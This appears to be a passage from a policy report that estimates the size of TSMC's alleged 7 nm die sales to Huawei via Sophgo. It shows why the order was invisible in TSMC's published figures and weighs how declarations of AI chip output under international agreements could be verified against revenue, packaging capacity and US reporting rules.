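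The Reuters story described only a possible penalty for TSMC, although Patel and colleagues and Notebookcheck both wrote as though the fine were settled. The process usually begins when the department sends a company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond (Taiwan News). TSMC's annual report, written in early 2026, says the company was still answering the authorities' requests for information. The only material legal proceeding the report lists is a patent dispute.

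Neither TSMC nor the US government appears to have announced a charge, settlement or fine by early December 2026. The investigation may still be open. In a statement on another case, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they do not typically comment on ongoing investigations. A $1 billion fine would equal about 1.8% of TSMC's 2025 profit.

Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules flag* that U.S. export rules no longer let a foundry rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance. The new controls extend to 16 nm and 14 nm chips, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they show that their products comply.

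### The size of the order

Converting the dies into wafers and dollars takes four steps:

1. Assume that each die measures about 665 mm², an often-quoted estimate for the 910B. About 77 whole dies then fit on a wafer.
2. Assume a yield of 65%, the same as for Nvidia's B200. This gives 50 good dies per wafer.
3. Divide 2.9 million dies by 50, which gives 58,000 wafers.
4. Multiply by $10,000, a rough guess at the price of a 7 nm wafer. The order was then worth $580 million.

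With 2 million dies and a yield of 85%, the order falls to 31,000 wafers, worth $310 million. With 2.9 million dies and a yield of 50%, it rises to 75,000 wafers, worth $750 million. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Huawei's purchases through Sophgo, about $500 million, is within this range. The reported penalty also suggests a figure in the upper part of the range. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions (TelecomLead), so a fine of $1 billion would normally require sales of at least $500 million.

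The dates are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* dates Huawei's wafer purchases to 2023–2025, but TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo by the end of October 2024. The table therefore shows two cases for the $580 million order. In one, TSMC sold the wafers evenly over the seven quarters from January 2023 to September 2024. In the other, it sold them all in the last three of those quarters, which would have made them easier to see.

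Both columns use TSMC's average quarterly revenue for the first three quarters of 2024, which was about $21.1 billion. Wafers brought in about $18.4 billion of that, including about $3.2 billion from 7 nm wafers. TSMC's quarterly revenue was somewhat lower in 2023, so the first column slightly understates the order's share in that year.

| | Over seven quarters | Over three quarters |
|---|---|---|
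| Sales per quarter | $83 million | $193 million |
| Share of net revenue | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Share of 7 nm revenue | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Addition to 7 nm's share of wafer revenue | 0.45 points | 1.05 points |
| Largest rounding error in that share | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

### Whether a reader could have noticed

In the first case, the order was too small to change the rounded 7 nm share. In the second, it would have raised the published share by one percentage point, for example from 17% to 18%, but a reader who saw 18% could not have known that the share would have been 17% without the order.

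The accounts give exact 7 nm revenue, which includes the order, so more precise figures would not have helped. To spot the order, an analyst would have had to predict 7 nm revenue from all other customers to within a few per cent, and ordinary changes in demand are much larger than that. Revenue at 7 nm rose from $13.0 billion in 2024 to $14.8 billion in 2025, an increase of three times the value of the order.

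The Sophgo order cannot be identified in TSMC's figures, even with the date it ended. TSMC cut ties with Sophgo in October 2024, so sales from the order should have disappeared after that. Revenue from 7 nm chips nevertheless stayed at about $3.2 billion in the fourth quarter, so other customers' orders must have filled any gap. The 7 nm share fell from an average of 17.6% in the first three quarters of 2024 to 14% in the fourth because 3 nm and 5 nm revenue had grown.

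TSMC's revenue from China doesn't reveal the order either. In US dollars, it rose about 2% in 2025, from $10.3 billion to $10.5 billion, even though TSMC had lost Sophgo as a customer and could no longer ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The list of major customers was even less likely to show the order, because a customer had to spend $9 billion in 2024 to appear on it, about 15 times the value of all the Huawei dies.

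The two main methods of counting AI chips would also have missed the dies made for Huawei. Counts of leading-edge wafers start at 5 nm, and these dies came from 7 nm wafers. Estimates based on CoWoS capacity cover only what TSMC packages, but Huawei apparently received bare dies and had them packaged elsewhere. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes a "die bank" that Huawei drew on through 2024 and 2025. Some of the wafers TSMC sold in 2023 or 2024 therefore became accelerators a year or more later.

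A table of 7 nm revenue by location of customers' headquarters would have come closest to exposing the order. If Chinese companies' share of 7 nm revenue matched their 11.5% share of total revenue, they spent about $1.5 billion at that node in 2024. Sophgo would have accounted for between a sixth and two-fifths of that, enough to produce a visible jump. An analyst could then have asked which Chinese company was buying so much, but the table would have led them to Sophgo at most, not to Huawei.

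People inside TSMC had much more information. Spread evenly, the order was worth about $330 million a year, more than six times the average for customers outside the top ten. TSMC also had the design, and could compare its size with what the company knew about the customer.

#### A small order with a large effect

Dies from an order worth less than 1% of TSMC's revenue supplied much of China's leading AI chip programme. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They estimate that both numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

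The effect was smaller when measured in computing power. The earlier SemiAnalysis article rates a 910C at about a third of an Nvidia Blackwell. If Huawei turned all 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, the 1.45 million accelerators would match roughly 480,000 Blackwells, a little over half of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. The real figure may be lower, because Huawei also needed enough high-bandwidth memory to use the dies.

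### A hidden user, not hidden production

TSMC shipped these wafers to a paying customer and recorded the revenue, so a complete count of its 7 nm output would have included all 58,000 or so. The secret was that Huawei would use the dies in AI accelerators that US rules barred TSMC from making.

The case shows that a complete and accurate revenue total can include a large illegal supply of AI chips. It therefore isn't evidence about whether TSMC could leave production out of its revenue, which also matters to anyone checking declared chip output against the accounts. TechInsights found the dies by opening a finished product, which it could do only after Huawei had put the product on sale. By then TSMC had probably made most of the dies.

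Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC, and that it had also obtained data-centre CPUs made at 5 nm. TSMC's reply about the 910C die does not address those products. If the claim is true, these orders would be even harder to detect in the published figures. TSMC earned about $37.9 billion from 5 nm wafers in 2025, so a $500 million order would have been 1.3% of that.

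## Checking a declaration of AI chip output against the published figures

Several recent proposals for international AI agreements would have governments track new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six include tracking of chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and two include caps on output. One of the two with caps is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans.

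Much of this work is about following individual chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, shipping papers and the records of the data centre that received them. But inspectors can only sample chips that have been listed, so they would miss any that a factory left off the list. A declared total helps because inspectors can compare it with the factory's revenue.

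TSMC could declare wafers (by node), packages or finished accelerators. Wafers are the easiest to compare with its accounts, but an agreement would limit accelerators. A declaration with all three would be harder to fake, since the numbers would have to be consistent with each other as well as with the accounts. The agreement would also have to say whether a wafer counts when TSMC starts it or when TSMC sells it, because revenue can only be used to check sales.

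### The steps

1. Multiply the declared wafers at each node by a low and a high wafer price, which gives a range of revenue.
2. Compare that range with TSMC's revenue at the node, using the quarterly accounts if they are out. If actual revenue is above the range, the declaration probably leaves out some wafers.
3. Work out how many CoWoS wafers the declared packages needed, and compare that with estimated capacity.
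4. Compare the declared growth with revenue growth, and with capital spending two to three years earlier.
5. List what remains unexplained, including spare packaging capacity and any claim that no published figure can test.

### An invented declaration

Suppose TSMC had declared the amounts below for the third quarter of 2026. These amounts are invented, but the prices, revenue and capacity are the estimates from earlier sections.

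| Claim | Declared | What it implies | Figure to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers sold | 600,000 | $10.2–13.2 billion | $13.0 billion | Passes |
| 5 nm wafers sold | 400,000 | $6.4–7.6 billion | $11.1 billion | Fails |
| 2 nm wafers sold | 110,000 | $2.4–3.3 billion | $3.2 billion | Passes |
| Accelerator packages, B300-sized | 3.2 million | 211,000 CoWoS wafers | Capacity of 266,000–322,000 | Passes |
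| 3 nm wafers used for accelerators | 150,000 | | None | Cannot be tested |

The declared 400,000 wafers at 5 nm are too few to account for $11.1 billion in revenue, because their average price would have to be about $27,600. Epoch AI's highest price estimates are $19,000 for 5 nm wafers and $20,000 for 4 nm wafers, which TSMC reports as 5 nm. Even at $22,000, which allows for a further 10% price rise, TSMC would have had to sell about 500,000 wafers. The declaration therefore omits at least 100,000 wafers, enough for 1.9 million accelerators the size of Nvidia's B200.

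TSMC might have an innocent explanation. If it had counted wafers when it started them, it could have sold 100,000 more from stock. Those wafers would have cost roughly $600 million to make at TSMC's average gross margin. That is about 5% of its stock at the end of June, going by the margins and inventory days in 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Changes at other nodes could easily hide a fall of that size, so an inspector would need to see stock by node. TSMC could not keep selling from stock indefinitely, so this explanation would no longer be believable if its declarations stayed 100,000 wafers too low for a year.

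The declared package count passes the check against CoWoS capacity, but that check catches only declarations that are too high, and a company evading a limit would declare too few. The declared packages leave 55,000 to 111,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity unaccounted for, enough for another 0.8 to 1.7 million accelerators. An inspector should ask what that capacity was used for. It is still too small for TSMC to have packaged all 1.9 million accelerators that the missing 5 nm wafers could have supplied, so some of the dies would have had to go to another packaging company, into storage or into other products.

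No published figure can test the claim that only 150,000 of the 3 nm wafers became accelerators, because TSMC doesn't break down each node's revenue by platform. Revenue from 3 nm was $13.0 billion, less than either HPC's $31.8 billion or the other platforms' roughly $15 billion, so HPC's share of it could be anything from zero to 100%. The private forecast that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 doesn't contradict the claim either, because that share includes CPUs and networking chips. If the true number were 200,000 wafers, the extra 50,000 would be enough for about 950,000 B200-sized accelerators, yet TSMC's 3 nm revenue could be the same.

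#### Growth and capital spending

The declaration gives a total of 1.11 million wafers across the three nodes, 17% more than Epoch AI's count for a year earlier. Revenue from those nodes rose 56%, so the average price per wafer would have had to rise by a third. At Epoch AI's fixed prices, the shift towards newer nodes would raise it by only about 7%. This supports the 5 nm result but isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same revenue.

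Capital spending doesn't help much in this case. Growth of 17% is plausible after the flat spending of 2023 and 2024, but so is growth of 40%, because TSMC also got more wafers out of its existing fabs.

The comparison should be more useful later in the decade. If TSMC declared flat output for 2028 and 2029, after budgeting at least $60 billion for 2026 alone, either its new fabs would be idle or the declaration would be missing wafers. Idle fabs would probably lower its gross margin, so an inspector could check the margin to judge which was more likely.

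#### What would get through

The revenue comparison would catch a large understatement of total leading-edge output, which for a single node means roughly a fifth or more. If TSMC had actually sold 632,000 wafers at 5 nm, it could have declared about 500,000 and still passed the check at a price of $22,000 per wafer.

Checking a declaration against the published figures would not catch a false split between AI chips and other chips made at the same node, or a falsely reported yield. A company that claimed half its dies had failed, when only 15% had, could hide two in every five accelerators without changing its wafer count. As the Huawei dies showed, a correct count at the factory also doesn't establish who will use the chips.

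### How far the figures can be trusted

TSMC has strong reasons to report its total revenue honestly. An auditor checks its annual accounts, and false figures would break securities law in Taiwan and the United States, where investors could also sue because its shares trade in New York. Its customers record the same payments as costs, so a false total would have to match the books of Nvidia and Apple to go unnoticed. Many analysts also watch the results, and LSEG's average profit forecast for the third quarter of 2026 drew on 16 of them, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

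But these protections exist for investors, who mostly worry that a company will exaggerate its sales. A limit on AI chips would instead tempt a company to hide sales. Suppose TSMC made 100,000 extra 5 nm wafers and left the revenue out of its books. The $600 million cost would still appear, and would lower that quarter's gross margin by about 1.3 percentage points. TSMC's margin fell by 1.3 points in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to starting up 2 nm production. There is no reason to doubt that explanation, but an outsider could easily mistake hidden production of this size for an ordinary change in costs.

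The more detailed figures are less trustworthy than the annual total. The monthly figures and the percentages released on results day are unaudited. An auditor looks at the breakdown of revenue by platform in the accounts, but can confirm that TSMC followed its own definition of high-performance computing (HPC) without knowing how many of the HPC chips were for AI.

TSMC can also change a category, as it did with AI processors in January 2025, or decline to update a figure, as it did with the growth rate for AI chips in July 2026. An agreement that relied on voluntary figures would need a rule for what happens when TSMC stops publishing one. The figures are believable now partly because nobody uses them to enforce a limit on chips. An agreement that did so would give TSMC a new reason to choose its categories carefully.

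### Which disclosures would help most

Publishing the number of wafers at each node would remove the largest error in the revenue comparison, which comes from guessing the wafer price. But anyone could then divide revenue by wafers to get TSMC's average price. Customers could use that price in negotiations, and Samsung and Intel could use it to undercut TSMC. Publishing the number a year late would reduce the harm and still expose a false declaration eventually.

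A count of the CoWoS wafers TSMC processes, listed by variant, would probably improve an estimate of total accelerators the most. It would replace guesses about capacity and the share of capacity in use, leaving only packages per wafer and yield to estimate. It would also be less commercially sensitive, because TSMC doesn't publish the CoWoS revenue needed to work out the price. TSMC's packaging partners would have to report too, and the rules would need to cover bought-in parts. For example, according to a headline carried with 张's article, TSMC gave GlobalFoundries a $2 billion order for silicon interposers.

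Testing the invented declaration's claim about AI output would require a figure for that output under a fixed definition. Such a definition is hard to set because a foundry may not know what a chip is for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, notes in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can bar foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge even from the file. BIS therefore prefers measures that the manufacturer can verify, such as the node and the number of transistors.

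A workable definition of an AI chip might be any package that combines a leading-edge logic die with HBM. TSMC can see both parts whenever it does the packaging itself, and the definition wouldn't change each time a new kind of AI product appeared. It would include some chips that aren't AI accelerators and miss accelerators that don't use HBM, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. Those errors would do less harm than a changing definition, because inspectors could still compare one year with the next.

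### Trade secrecy and the 2021 request

The US government asked TSMC for some of this information during the 2021 chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked chipmakers for annual sales by type of chip, node and end use, along with inventories, spare capacity, and the three largest customers for each of the products with the longest order backlogs. Answering was voluntary, and companies could mark pages as confidential if they also supplied a public version.

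TSMC objected at first. Its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said it would "definitely not leak" sensitive information, especially about customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other ways to require the data, and Taiwan's economy minister promised to help companies that faced unreasonable demands.

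Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reported that TSMC submitted two confidential documents and a public questionnaire. The questionnaire gave different chip types' shares of production and revenue for 2019 and 2020, but left out customer names, inventories and bottlenecks. TSMC said its response contained no customer-specific information, but the contents of the confidential documents remain unknown.

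The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses and published only combined results. For example, buyers' median inventory of the chips they found hardest to get fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021 (*Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*). The department also said it was following up with companies whose answers were less complete than their peers'.

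TSMC's stated objection was mainly about its customers. That is a weak reason to withhold total wafers by node or total CoWoS wafers, since those totals don't identify customers, but a better reason not to publish AI output, because Nvidia accounts for so much of it. The episode shows that a government can collect confidential answers from competing companies and publish something useful without revealing any one company's answers. It doesn't show that TSMC would hand over what an inspector needs, because the request was voluntary and outsiders can't see how much TSMC held back.

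#### Reporting duties since 2025

Foundries now have a reporting duty that comes much closer to a declaration. The 2025 rule requires them to tell BIS every quarter who designed certain advanced chips, what the products are and how many they sold. But it covers only chips from designers that BIS calls "authorized", which have met basic conditions but have not yet passed its full review. Designers on a separate "approved" list are exempt. That list began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the reports leave out nearly all the AI accelerators TSMC makes.

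The rule is meant to catch front companies like the one that allegedly ordered dies for Huawei, so it makes sense that it exempts approved designers. But the exemption leaves a large gap when the reports are used to count chips. If BIS extended the same report to approved designers, it would have something close to a count of TSMC's AI chips by model. BIS's reporting quarters end a month later than TSMC's, so BIS would have to adjust for that before comparing the reports with TSMC's accounts.

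The foundry rule's legal status has also been in some doubt. Its licence requirement first appeared in another rule, on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which BIS said it would not enforce. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in effect. The chairman wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC has followed the rule throughout. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes the rule as still in effect.

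Chip designers could supply a second count. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies seeking licences to export certain chips to state how many units they have shipped in the United States. An inspector could compare the designer's numbers with the foundry's, which would be more informative than comparing either with revenue.

#### An international inspector

Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for giving data in confidence to an international inspector. Scher and colleagues point out that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, yet the agency publishes detailed reports. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts the agency's inspections through an agreement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC.

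Inspectors could test claims that cannot be checked against revenue figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check whether fabs have their declared capacity. If inspectors also had access to TSMC's orders, they could check how many 3 nm wafers went into accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a system that tracks every AI chip from fabrication onwards to be technically sufficient, but they do not analyze commercial and sovereignty problems.

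For TSMC those problems could be the larger obstacle. In 2021 it was reluctant to give customer data even to the United States, where most of its customers have their headquarters. The draft treaty would put the United States and China jointly in charge of the inspecting body. Taiwan and TSMC's American customers would have good reason to fear that China could learn about production plans and customers' orders under any confidentiality rules. They might accept the disclosure of combined totals for wafers and packages. But an inspector would need access to individual orders to check the split between AI and other chips, and that would be much harder to agree on.
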